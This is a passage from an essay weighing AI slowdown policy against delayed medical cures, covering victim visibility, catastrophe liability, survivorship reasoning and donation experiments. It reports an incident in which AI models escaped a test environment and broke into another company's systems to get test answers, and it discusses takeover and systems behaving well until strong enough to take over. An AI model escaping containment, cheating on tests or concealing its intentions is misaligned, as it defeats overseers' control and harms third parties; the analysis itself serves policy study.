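But before an AI catastrophe happens, it is also hard to connect a decision to its victims. If a laboratory trains a more powerful model, nobody can show that this step, rather than a later one by a competitor, will lead to a catastrophe, or that there will be one at all. Connecting the decision to any deaths requires a chain of forecasts about what AI systems will be able to do and whether people will be able to control them, just as connecting a slowdown to cancer deaths requires a similar chain of forecasts about what the same systems would have discovered. One set of forecasts may be better founded than the other, but the victims are not visible in either case.

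### If the victims would be everyone

The opposite objection is that the victims of extinction are easy to name because they would be everyone, including anyone who hears the warning.

People who are told that AI will probably kill them do not always react as if they had received bad news about themselves. In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times article, the reporter recalls that when they first met, Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5%. The reporter writes, "I didn't take it personally," which few patients would say if a doctor gave them the same odds of dying.

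The line is partly a joke, and the reporter may not have believed the number. Remmelt describes intelligent people who react differently. When they hear about the risk, they immediately think about it only in terms of their own lives, such as how they would prefer to die. These are anecdotes, and they support different conclusions.

The miners under a single roof all had names, but the roof had only a 1% chance of falling, so none of them was at high risk and none was an identified victim. The same is true of everyone alive if the chance of extinction is small. If the chance is 50%, as Irving thinks, then everyone is at high risk, and it is harder to insist that they are only statistical victims. They would still differ from the trapped miner, because nobody would stand out from the rest. Whether people's concern, or morality, requires a victim to stand out is a separate question.

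A supporter of faster AI can draw up almost the same list. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since everyone now alive is on course to die within decades. If being on a list of everyone makes someone a known victim, the victims of disease are known too.

Bostrom's list assumes that superintelligence would have ended ageing and that nobody ever builds it. A two-year slowdown would have fewer victims, namely the people who die shortly before a treatment arrives but would have received it without the slowdown. Almost anyone could be among them, and nobody could identify them in advance.

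Even a list of everyone alive today would not quite match the people whom extinction would kill. If the catastrophe came in 2045, it would kill teenagers who were not yet born when governments were deciding what to do in 2026. Many of the older people who took part in those decisions would already have died of other causes.

Some arguments for caution also count people who would never be born. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* describes an estimate by Bostrom that humanity's future could include more than 10^23 lives. The essay argues against letting this number settle the matter, partly because an AI that replaced humanity would not necessarily end all intelligent life. But anyone who does count these people is adding victims whom nobody could name, even after a catastrophe. They are even less visible than a patient who dies because a drug has not been discovered,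 so counting them makes it less plausible that caution protects the more visible victims.

### What the reply leaves open

If the symmetry reply is correct, opponents of a slowdown cannot dismiss fears of an AI catastrophe as the usual sympathy for people with names and faces, and supporters cannot claim that theirs are the only victims people fail to see. Walsh and Remmelt may be right that the public cares too little about extinction compared with a child who needs an operation. But if the alternative to a slowdown is faster medical research, the people who would benefit are mostly statistical too.

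We can't tell from the reply how many people are in danger. If a decision exposes ten unidentified people to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, the expected number of deaths is 0.01. If it exposes eight billion equally unidentified people to the same chance, the expected number is 8 million.

Officials might also be too cautious about smaller accidents, where the comparison with drugs works better. If criminals used an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, reporters could name the patients, and Congress could question whoever had approved the model. Hassett was talking about cyberattacks when he proposed treating AI models like drugs. *An FDA for AI* gives a more everyday example of excessive caution. For years, people could send off a saliva sample to learn about their ancestry, but the FDA would not let them get health information from the same test.

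A government agency set up to prevent extinction might therefore spend much of its time worrying about hospitals. If its staff held back useful models mainly because they feared a scandal, the critics could fairly complain about the agency, but they would need other evidence that people worry too much about extinction.

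## The view that a catastrophe is harder to see because no one can account for it afterwards

An agency that holds back a useful AI model for fear of a scandal expects people to be around afterwards to react, but an extinction would leave no reporters, committees or courts. This suggests a stronger position than the symmetry reply: the seen-unseen argument has the imbalance backwards, and people overlook extinction more easily than delayed cures because nobody will be able to look back on it.

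### The tragedy of the uncommons

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor who once worked on environmental policy at the White House, has developed this position most fully. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) begins with the better-known tragedy of the commons, in which many people each gain by taking a little more from something they share, such as a fishery, until they ruin it. Societies can overcome this problem because they learn from experience to act together. People see catches fall and prices rise, and they have time to agree on limits before the fish are gone.

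A tragedy of the uncommons is the mishandling of a catastrophe so rare that nobody gets practice at preventing it. Wiener was already using the phrase in *Book Reviews* (2005), his discussion of the judge Richard Posner's book on extinction risks. Wiener warned that an asteroid strike or an attack with an engineered disease might come without the gradual worsening that alerts people to an emptying fishery.

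Wiener gives three main reasons why people neglect such risks. The first is the *unavailability heuristic*, by which people discount a danger if they can't recall an example of it. Walsh makes much the same point about extinction. The second is *mass numbing*, in which sympathy fails to keep up with the number of victims. The third is *underdeterrence*, in which legal or political penalties fail to discourage a harm because it is so large that nobody could impose or pay them.

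There is evidence that people underestimate rare dangers, even ones that have struck before. According to the review *High impact low probability events*, homeowners in flood-prone areas often go without flood insurance, and building owners take earthquake protection less seriously than engineers do. After a disaster, vivid images often make people overestimate the chance of another. People may prepare too little before a disaster and overreact after it, but no one would be left to react after human extinction.

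The engineers fit another of Wiener's claims. The public tends to worry more than experts do about dangers that people have experienced and remember vividly. Wiener expects the opposite with rare catastrophes, because experts can work out a danger from theory while most people wait for an example.

Wiener's 2005 review also mentions research that points the other way. Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others found that people sometimes neglect routine risks and exaggerate rare ones they dread. If people react to AI this way, they neglect heart disease and exaggerate the risk of extinction, as opponents of a slowdown believe. Films could have either effect. Andreessen thinks The Terminator and similar stories have made people too afraid of technology, but Wiener thinks Hollywood films about asteroid collisions make such disasters seem silly. None of this research measures which effect is stronger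 for AI.

Wiener's main claim about policy, which does not depend on the psychology, is that our inability to learn from experience is a better reason than uncertainty for precaution against rare catastrophes. The common argument from uncertainty is that governments should restrict a technology until somebody knows whether it is safe.

Uncertainty can even be a reason to go ahead, if going ahead would resolve it. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, recommends rules that regulators can revise as evidence comes in, particularly where experience will probably settle an open question. If regulators don't know how safe a drug is, they can license it for a limited group of patients, then widen or withdraw the licence depending on the results. They cannot do this with a technology whose first serious failure might kill everyone.

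### Which steps of correction would fail

Early car airbags saved adults but killed children. Wiener describes how people fixed this by making children ride in the back seat and designing airbags that adjust to the person in front of them. People could correct the mistake only because they survived it and could see who was dying.

Societies correct many of their mistakes through a similar cycle. Someone is harmed, and someone else discovers the cause. The public or a court assigns blame, the victims or their families may be compensated, and a new rule makes a repetition less likely. Governments try to improve this process with safety boards that investigate crises and with reviews of important standards every five or ten years.

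After a sudden extinction, nobody would be left to discover the cause. A slower one might leave time to find the cause and assign blame. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, imagines that the people responsible might have a moment of horrified realisation before the end. But compensation would be pointless by then, and no new rule could prevent a second extinction.

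After a takeover, survivors might know exactly what had happened and which company had built the system. They still couldn't obtain compensation or enforce new rules, because both require someone with the power to seize assets and enforce laws. This follows partly from defining an AI catastrophe as a *permanent* loss of control. If the survivors could regain control, punish the company and ban such systems, the event would count as a terrible accident rather than a catastrophe, and the cycle of correction would have worked.

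If control passed to AI gradually, people could also fail to discover that they had lost it. There might be no identifiable day when it happened, and the survivors might rely on AI systems for most of what they knew about it.

A commenter on Bostrom's post about when to build superintelligence describes people who cannot check those in power, or even speak up without permission. The commenter is worried about a few humans who control AI. But whether those humans or an AI held power, people could know that they had been wronged and be unable to do anything about it.

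### How people can correct a delay

Deaths caused by delay can still lead to policy changes that could help later patients. Years after the FDA delayed beta blockers, researchers estimated how many patients had died, and critics used their figures to argue for faster approvals. ACT UP got the rules for AIDS drugs changed while many of its members were still alive to benefit.

A parliament could reverse an AI slowdown in much the same way, without an accurate count of the dead. It would only need to notice that the slowdown was achieving little, or that the AI systems still allowed were finding treatments safely.

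Bostrom describes how a postponement could be extended repeatedly. If the people who decide are always young and healthy enough to gain from waiting a few more decades, they will wait, and a new group of young and healthy people may then make the same choice. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but worries more about it if a single dominant country or an international body controls the timing.

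A slowdown could also contribute to an extinction. Bostrom expects the danger from technologies other than AI to grow, and thinks superintelligence could help people defend themselves against new biological weapons. If an engineered plague killed everyone while governments were holding AI back, nobody would be left to account for the mistake of slowing it down either. Wiener's argument therefore doesn't automatically favour slowing AI, and he says that those who take precautions against one catastrophe must check whether they are making another more likely.

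### Why liability fails

Fear of a lawsuit often makes companies careful. Even some very large disasters end up in court, such as the wildfires and rising seas discussed in *Litigating Catastrophe*. But the threat weakens once the damage exceeds what a company can pay.

Suppose a company worth 500 billion dollars is about to release an AI system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 50 trillion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 50 billion dollars. A court could take no more than the company has, so the company's own expected loss is only 500 million dollars. A safety measure that halved the risk would save society 25 billion dollars on average, but would save the company only 250 million dollars. If the measure costs 5 billion dollars, the company has no financial reason to adopt it.

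If an AI caused human extinction, no court would be left to make the company responsible pay damages. The company's owners would die too, so they have some reason to be careful. Yudkowsky argues that even reckless scientists and faceless corporations need a world to pursue their goals in, so anyone who destroys the Earth will probably do it by mistake. But owners who care only about their own lives and money will spend far less on avoiding that mistake than the deaths of eight billion people would justify. They may also underestimate the danger.

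Making the companies share responsibility would not solve this. Some legal systems let victims collect the full sum from any one of several wrongdoers. Responding to a suggestion of this kind in an online discussion, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil said it would raise the largest sum victims could realistically collect by less than a factor of ten, and would do little good if nobody was alive to sue or the legal system had stopped working.

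### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore proposes that when something smaller goes wrong, courts make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe through *punitive damages*, meaning damages beyond what the victims lost. *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), an interview, calls the disasters that would lead to such lawsuits "nearly catastrophic".

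Suppose releasing an AI system carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 million of damage, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion. The expected damage is $1 million from the accident and $100 million from the catastrophe. Ordinary damages would make the company pay only for the accident. If the accident happened, a court could make the company pay for the risk of catastrophe too by adding $10 billion in punitive damages. A 1% chance of paying that sum comes to $100 million, the same as the expected damage from the catastrophe.

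The accident would have to be relevant to the catastrophe. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* explains that Weil would use punitive damages where an AI system did fairly little harm but the evidence showed things could easily have gone much worse. An AI system that copied itself onto other computers before its developers caught it might qualify, but a chatbot that gave someone bad tax advice hardly would.

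American courts could not simply start doing this. Weil writes in his own summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that current law requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) warned that abandoning liability could leave a dangerous gap in regulation. In February 2026 he took his proposal to Harvard Law School, whose announcement, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), lists three parts: strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful; compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities; and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

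In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that even if strict liability made AI safer, it could greatly increase what people pay to insure themselves against injury and leave those it was supposed to protect worse off. This objection matters most for ordinary injuries. Nobody can buy useful insurance against extinction, so the objection has little bearing on whether punitive damages could deter conduct that risks it.

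An advantage of compulsory insurance is that the company pays before anything goes wrong. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* considers it for laboratories that do dangerous research, and suggests that insurers' desire for profit could lead them to price the risk properly. But insurers would price in damage only up to the most they could be made to pay. An insurer that will pay out at most 10 billion dollars has no reason to charge more for a system that might cause 10 trillion dollars of damage than for one that is equally likely to go wrong but might cause 10 billion. A tax based on the estimated risk, which *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* mentions alongside insurance and lawsuits, would have no such ceiling, but officials would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

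Weil's proposal needs such an estimate too. Another weakness is that companies might work hard to prevent embarrassing small accidents while doing little about the catastrophe. Weil accepts that this could happen, and in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* he says that the size of punitive damages should depend heavily on whether preventing the small accident would also make the catastrophe less likely. Even then, a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over would give no one a reason to sue before then.

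### What survivors can infer from having survived

People have worried about the end of the world many times, and it has not ended. This record is less reassuring than it may seem, because humanity must have survived for anyone to check it.

Two theories about a technology might seem equally likely before anyone uses it. On the first, the technology has a 1% chance of killing everyone in any given decade, and on the second, a 50% chance. If everyone is still alive after five decades, then by the usual rules of probability the survivors should be about 97% confident in the first theory, because the chance of everyone surviving that long was about 95% on the first theory and only 3% on the second.

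Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can infer from their survival that the risk of extinction was low. Some argue that they cannot, because only survivors can examine the record. It would therefore contain no extinctions whether the risk was high or low, so it cannot help anyone choose between the two. This problem is called an *observation selection effect*, because the way people come to have the evidence determines what it can show.

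Others reply with the story of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have noticed any other outcome, but would be foolish to conclude nothing from it, because the marksmen are far more likely to have missed on purpose than by chance. On this view, survival is evidence of safety even though only survivors can observe it.

The reply seems right, but five decades without a catastrophe are much weaker evidence of AI's safety than the calculation suggests. The calculation assumes that the technology stays equally dangerous throughout, while AI systems keep getting more capable. A chess program's harmlessness in 1997 is no evidence about a system that can do most of the work of a research laboratory. People can study earlier cases of some dangers. Wiener's 2005 review notes that researchers can look for traces of past asteroid collisions,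 but have nothing comparable for a particle accelerator accident that destroys the Earth. There are likewise no past AI takeovers to study.

Some arguments that extinction is unlikely don't rely on the record. Matthew Barnett, for example, sees no plausible way for intelligent life from Earth to die out in the near future, partly because AI systems could live in places where no animal could. He counts those AI systems as intelligent life, so he could be right even if every human died.

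Survivors may also judge a past gamble too kindly. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and all goes well. People get their cures, and the laboratory's critics look foolish. This happens nine times out of ten, even though the gamble is just as dangerous each time. Later reviews would only cover gambles that succeeded, because no one would be left to review one that killed everyone.

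### The escape of July 2026

One objection to Wiener is that people can learn about the risk of extinction from smaller accidents, which may show them what can go wrong while there is still time to act. There was a real case of this in the summer of 2026.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), they used a previously unknown security flaw to reach the internet and then broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) called it the first publicly known incident of its kind, and said that no human had directed the attack and that it had been detected and dealt with.

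This time the process of correction began. Experts told Fortune that the models might have reached a risk category for which OpenAI's own policies call for a temporary pause in development. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* recounts that on 3 August a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about "red flags" that had reportedly come before the break-in. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reported that the White House might consider an independent regulator for AI models, and that the head of Google DeepMind had called for a dedicated oversight body.

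New rules came more slowly. In September, Faegre Drinker reported that the government had substantially scaled back a planned clearinghouse for cybersecurity problems. The White House said it had finished a framework for deciding which advanced models an executive order covered, but did not say what was in it or who had reviewed it.

More such warnings may come. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* argues that AI capabilities are advancing much faster than computer security, so many more models may escape unless somebody deliberately slows development. If so, Wiener's comparison with a disaster that strikes without any signal does not fit AI very well, and the fishery, where plenty of bad news came before the end, may be a closer match.

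But accidents like these mostly teach people about systems that get caught. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so to get test answers, and people noticed and stopped them. A more capable system might escape without anyone noticing, and people could fix every flaw the weaker models exposed and still be unprepared for it. Frequent incidents can also make people stop paying attention. Wiener's 2005 review reports Posner's worry that false alarms lull the public. It also cites the biologist Jared Diamond, who weighs the downsides of alarms much as Posner does and concludes that people must put up with some false ones to hear the true ones.

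Developers can also learn from tests, without waiting for an accident. In one of his models, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows how dangerous a new superintelligence is, but that its developers test it repeatedly as safety research progresses. After each test, they revise their estimate of the danger, then decide whether to launch or wait. How much they learn depends on whether the system behaves in the tests as it would after launch. If it does, they can correct a mistake before it kills anyone.

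Wiener's claim needs a qualification because people can learn a good deal about the risk of an AI catastrophe beforehand, even though nobody could learn from one afterwards. A slowdown might give them more time to do this.

### People who die waiting cannot sue either

Another objection is that a mistaken delay is as final as extinction for a patient who dies waiting for a cure. If somebody's heart fails a year before AI would have produced a treatment, no later reform will bring that person back.

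Correcting a mistake seldom helps the people it has already killed, and it did not help the children killed by airbags. It mainly helps people who would otherwise suffer the same harm later, and after an extinction there are no such people.

However, this answer makes it harder to treat the lack of correction as an additional harm. The death toll of an extinction already includes everyone alive at the time, so no one survives to be harmed by the failure to learn from it. Any further loss could fall only on people who would have been born later, and Bostrom leaves them out of his calculation because he considers only the interests of people who already exist.

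Commenters under Bostrom's post argue about whether patients who miss a cure have been wronged. Bostrom does not join the argument. One commenter, who favours faster AI development, says that a pause would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress. Another replies that you can sue a factory whose pollution gave you cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure, or an agency that denied the scientist a grant.

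The first commenter answers that the scientist merely stopped contributing, while a government that imposes a pause stops others by force, more like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. The second commenter doesn't think force makes the difference. A surgeon who walks out in the middle of an operation has forced nobody, and the patient can still sue. Forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but the patients who might have benefited have no legal claim.

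The supporter of faster development then concedes that nobody could sue policymakers over a pause, but does not see why that matters, since the patients would be dead either way. The second commenter admits to having put the point badly and agrees that anyone who dies has suffered a harm, but holds the disease responsible for it rather than the regulator. On this view, it would be fairer to call the deaths a *cost* of the pause, as Bostrom does.

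The first commenter is right that the ability to sue is a poor test of whether a death matters. The victims of an extinction couldn't sue either, and nobody concludes that killing them would be harmless. But the reasons differ. After a slowdown, a patient's family would lose in court because the law does not recognise their claim, whereas the families of extinction victims would have a strong claim but no court to hear it. Whether the law is right to treat the patients' claim as weaker is a moral question that doesn't depend on whether any courts remain.

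### Whether this breaks the tie

The fact that no one could hold officials to account after an extinction explains less about why they neglect the risk than it first seems to. If the FDA's critics are right, officials who delay a cure hardly ever face an inquiry either, and the difference between "never" and "hardly ever" is too small to much affect what a cautious official does.

The difference matters far more for whether a society can correct its mistake. A society that moves too slowly with AI can find this out and speed up, even if it takes far too long, while one that moves too fast may never get the chance to slow down. This is a reason to be more careful about moving too fast, but it has nothing to do with how visible the victims are, and it would apply just as much if everyone could name all of them in advance.

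The fact that nobody can undo an extinction also doesn't show that waiting is always right. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, a successful launch allows people to live for about 1,400 years on average. If safety research makes no progress, launching at once is best in this model even when the chance of catastrophe is 95%, because people who wait face the same danger later and some of them die in the meantime. If the danger instead starts at 50% and research halves it every year, the best choice is to wait almost four years. Extinction is irreversible in both cases, but waiting is worthwhile in the second because people use the time to make the launch safer.

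## Do people care less about victims they cannot name?

Supporters and opponents of an AI slowdown disagree about whether the victims of an AI catastrophe or the victims of delayed cures are harder to see, but both sides assume that people care less about victims they can't identify. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1990s, mostly by asking people for small donations. The early experiments seemed to confirm it, but several larger and more recent ones have not.

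### Four explanations for the girl with brown hair

Schelling's six-year-old differs from the extra hospital deaths in several ways. We know something about her, she will certainly die without the operation, she is already ill, and saving her would save everyone in her situation, because she is the only person in it. In *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) tried to find out which of these differences matters.

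In one study, 127 people, many of them students, read pairs of short stories about people in danger. One group of 86 read the stories mixed in with others and rated how important it was to remove each risk. The other 41 saw the two stories side by side and chose between them.

One pair of stories varied the *reference group*, the group against which people judge a number of deaths. In both stories, a road safety programme would save 25 lives a year. In one, these were 25 of the roughly 50,000 Americans who died on the roads each year, and in the other they were all 25 of the people who died each year at a particular interchange. Among the people who gave ratings, 44 rated the interchange programme as more important and 13 rated it as less important. Among those who compared the stories directly, and so could easily see that both programmes saved the same number of lives, 21 still chose the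 interchange programme and three chose the national one.

The other explanations had less support. Describing a crash victim as a young secretary on her way to her parents' for the weekend did not make people keener to send a helicopter. People also did not favour rescuing somebody already exposed to a pesticide over preventing the exposure; if anything, they preferred prevention. Certainty made some difference. When people rated the stories separately, 26 rated preventing ten certain deaths from contaminated yogurt as more important than preventing an expected ten deaths from an allergy, and 6 did the opposite. When people compared the stories directly, 11 favoured preventing the certain deaths and 8 favoured preventing the expected ones.

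In a second study, Jenni and Loewenstein questioned 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport. People again gave higher priority to a footbridge that would save two lives a year when those were two of the four deaths at an intersection than when they were two of 1,700 deaths across Pennsylvania. This time the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.06 rather than p < 0.05).

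Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that proportions might explain the whole effect. They also suggested a simpler explanation for the interchange result, which is that a programme ending every death in one place may sound more effective, or better value, than one that saves 25 people out of 50,000.

The airport study also tested a situation closer to an official's. Visitors imagined running a hospital on a tight budget. Some imagined they had refused an expensive experimental treatment to a child already dying of lead poisoning. Others imagined they had turned down a screening programme, after which a child in the community died of lead poisoning. Spending the money had a 0.1% chance of saving a life in both cases, but people said they would feel more responsible for the child in the hospital. The two children differed in all four ways, so the test can't show which difference made people feel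 more responsible.

### Giving to someone already chosen

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, suspected that proportions were not the whole explanation, and that people also respond to a victim being a particular person, even if they know nothing about who it is. Telling people a victim's name or age would not test this properly, because donors might be responding to those details instead.

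Small and Loewenstein avoided this problem with a game for 76 students. Everyone received $10 in tokens, and half then lost theirs in a draw. Each student who had kept the money could give some of it to a student who had lost it, identified only by a number. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Those who already had a number gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who had yet to draw one. About the same share of each group gave nothing, so the difference came from how much the givers gave.

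The "has been" and "will be" comparison mentioned earlier comes from a second experiment, run in airports and shopping centres around Pittsburgh. The researchers paid 234 people $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes for poor families. The letter described four families on a waiting list. Half the letters said the charity had already chosen which of them would get the next house, and the other half said it would choose later. Neither version said which family. People gave $2.93 on average when the family had already been chosen and $2.33 when it had not. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.05).

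If this effect is real, it works against both groups of victims in the AI dispute, because when a parliament votes on a slowdown, it is not yet settled who will be in either group.

### Rokia and the arithmetic questions

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, studied how stopping to think affects donors. They paid people on and around a university campus $5 to complete a survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. One version showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali facing severe hunger. The other gave only statistics, such as that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children.

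In the first of four studies, with 121 people, those who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average and those who read the statistics gave $1.17. Other participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. They gave $1.36 after reading about Rokia and $1.26 after reading the statistics. The lesson narrowed the gap almost entirely by reducing donations to Rokia.

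In the second study, with 99 people, the researchers tested whether the wording of the lesson explained the result. It made no significant difference whether the lesson described people as giving more to individuals or less to statistical victims. In the third, with 159 people, they put the statistics in the same letter as Rokia's photograph. Donations fell to $1.43, from $2.38 for her photograph and story alone.

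The letters were unchanged in the fourth study, but 165 people first did a task meant to change how they were thinking. Some did arithmetic problems, while others wrote down what they felt on hearing words such as "baby". Those who had done arithmetic gave less to Rokia, but the task did not affect donations to the statistical victims.

Legislators who read forecasts about AI are more like the people doing arithmetic than the people writing about babies. If these results hold for legislators, careful thought would reduce any special sympathy for the victims of a catastrophe without creating any for the patients who need a cure. This could remove a bias between the two groups.

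### The effect shrinks in larger studies

FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia research (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) and records it as a failure. In that study, identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in what people gave, and the upper end of the estimate was 0.3%.

Maier and colleagues also went back to earlier experiments. *The identifiable victim effect*, a 2016 review by Lee and Feeley, had combined 41 results and found a small correlation, 0.05, between identifying a victim and how much people helped. If donations typically vary by about $2 from person to person, that correlation means identified victims receive roughly 20 cents more than unidentified ones. In the first study, people who read about Rokia gave $1.66 more on average than people who read statistics. Lee and Feeley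 found the effect reliable mainly under certain conditions, such as when the victim was a single child in poverty, shown in a photograph, who bore little responsibility for being in need.

Even the 20-cent estimate may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, which inflates the average of published results. The three largest studies in the review found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004. When Maier and colleagues corrected for the missing results, the overall correlation fell to 0.002, or less than one cent in the same example. The data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

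Another well-known experiment has failed to replicate. In 2005 Kogut and Ritov reported that Israeli students were more willing to help one sick child if they had seen the child's name, age and picture, but that identifying a group of eight children did not have the same effect. In 2019 other researchers repeated the experiment with 2,003 Americans, 1,835 of whom remained after preplanned exclusions. Each participant read that one child or eight children would die unless somebody raised $500,000 for a drug, then said how much of a hypothetical $5 they would give. Identifying the children made no difference to the amount, whether there was one child or eight.

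That replication had a weakness: the money was hypothetical, and many participants offered the full $5, so a sympathetic photograph could not raise their donations. But *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a set of studies from 2024, also found that identifying victims made people more emotional without making them more willing to donate. In one of the studies, a letter from parents to their child who had died of cancer moved people more than a description of a hospital's work, but made them less willing to donate.

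People may still care more about victims such as trapped miners. Rokia is a borderline case of an identified victim, because donors read that she is poor and may go hungry, not that she will die on a known date unless someone acts. Jessica McClure, an 18-month-old who spent 58 hours in a well in Texas in 1987, fits the definition much better, and strangers sent her family more than $700,000. A case like hers would be hard to reproduce in an experiment, and famous rescues are a biased sample, because appeals that raise little money for a named child don't make the news.

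If the corrected figure is right, the symmetry reply is correct that extra concern for identified victims does not tilt policy towards delaying AI, but partly for the wrong reason. The tilt may be absent not only because both groups of victims are anonymous, but also because people hardly care more about identified victims than anonymous ones.

The complaint about the FDA holds up better, because officials could still fear blame even if donors gave as much to statistical victims as to Rokia. None of the donation experiments put participants at risk of public blame. The nearest thing to evidence comes from participants who imagined being hospital administrators, but they only had to say how responsible they would feel.

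### What each explanation predicts for extinction

The explanations also disagree about how people should react to the possibility of human extinction.

| What might increase concern | Extinction caused by AI | Patients who die because of a forgone cure |
|---|---|---|
| A victim who is already determined | Little concern, since nobody knows whether there will be victims | Little concern, since nobody knows whom the cure would have saved |
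| Certainty that someone will die | Little concern, unless the event seems nearly certain | Concern about the disease, but less about the delay |
| A large share of the reference group | Great concern, if people imagine everyone dying | Great concern for people with one fatal disease, little if the group is the whole population |
| A small number of victims | Very little concern for each person | Little concern for each person, but probably more than for extinction |

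If people care more about victims who make up a larger share of their group, they should find extinction alarming even though nobody can pick out a victim. No group of living people could be larger, and all of it would die. Of the explanations, this one seems to favour the victims of extinction most clearly.

But this depends on which share people have in mind. Everyone would die if the catastrophe happened, but if its probability is 5%, each person's risk of dying in it is also 5%. Jenni and Loewenstein treat a high share of deaths in a group as a high risk for each member. Measured that way, a 5% chance that everyone dies is no worse than a disease that is certain to kill one person in twenty. Their stories don't show which share people would have in mind, because none involved a group whose members would either all live or all die.

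Campaigners can also choose the group they measure deaths against. The roughly 170,000 people who die each day are only about 0.002% of the world's population, but an untreatable, fatal cancer kills all of its patients. A charity asking for faster AI could truthfully say that a cure would save all of them. Jenni and Loewenstein doubted that policy should depend on this kind of framing. They saw no good reason to treat a disease that kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population differently from one that everyone is susceptible to but that kills a tenth of them.

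The preference for saving a larger share of victims is less reliable than it looked in 1997. That year Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues published similar results, including a preference for saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 over saving 4,500 out of 250,000. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues repeated two of their experiments in *Numbing or sensitization?* (2021), using five new samples totalling 4,799 people. People preferred to save the larger share in two samples but the smaller share in the other three, which used the other experiment. Ziano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including how people compared the options and whether they favoured their own country. Because the effect changes direction between experiments, it is a poor basis for predicting how people will feel about extinction.

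The last explanation in the table, *numbing*, predicts the opposite. *Scope insensitivity* (Dickert and colleagues, 2015) describes a model in which each additional life saved counts for less than the one before. If, for illustration, concern grew with the square root of the number of deaths, a disaster that killed 8 billion people would cause only about 217 times as much concern as one that killed 170,000, despite being about 47,000 times as large. People would still worry more about extinction than about a day's deaths from all causes, but far less than the numbers warrant. They would also discount the patients, but less heavily, so numbing would make policy favour speed.

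Total concern may even fall as the number of victims rises. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, say that people's willingness to donate often falls this way. If so, extinction might move people less than one hungry child. But the experiments conflict here too. Some found a moderate fall in giving as numbers rose, others found no change, and at least one found that people gave slightly more to the larger group.

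Extrapolating from any of these experiments to 8 billion deaths is risky. The people who read about Rokia were well fed in Pennsylvania, and were in no danger whether or not they helped her. Anyone who considers human extinction is also considering their own death and the deaths of their family.

### How people judge extinction

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that 78% of 183 Americans considered human extinction bad. On average, participants felt strongly that people should prevent it, and thought funding prevention was more important than funding other areas of government such as education and health care.

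The main experiment used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone agrees that each is worse than the one before. Parfit asked which step is worse, from no catastrophe to 80% or from 80% to 100%. The first step involves four times as many deaths, so somebody who counts only deaths will choose it. People who think mainly about the future will probably choose the second, because the survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild.

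Schubert and colleagues asked 1,251 British participants, divided among five versions of the question, whether the step from no deaths to 80% of a group dying was worse than the step from 80% to the whole group. In the basic version, only 23% of the 213 people who ranked the outcomes in the expected order thought the second step was worse. The figure was 19% in an American sample and 37% among Oxford students. If killing *all* of a group caused a special kind of alarm, more people should have chosen the second step. But the result fits both a simple count of deaths and numbing, since in both cases the last 20% adds less than the first 80%.

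Other versions suggest that sympathy for the victims held people's attention. When the animals dying were zebras, 44% of the British participants thought the second step was worse. When the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them, 47% did, though the equivalent change among Americans was too small to be significant. A reminder that humanity might otherwise have a long future raised the figure to 50%, and the promise of an extremely good future raised it to 77%.

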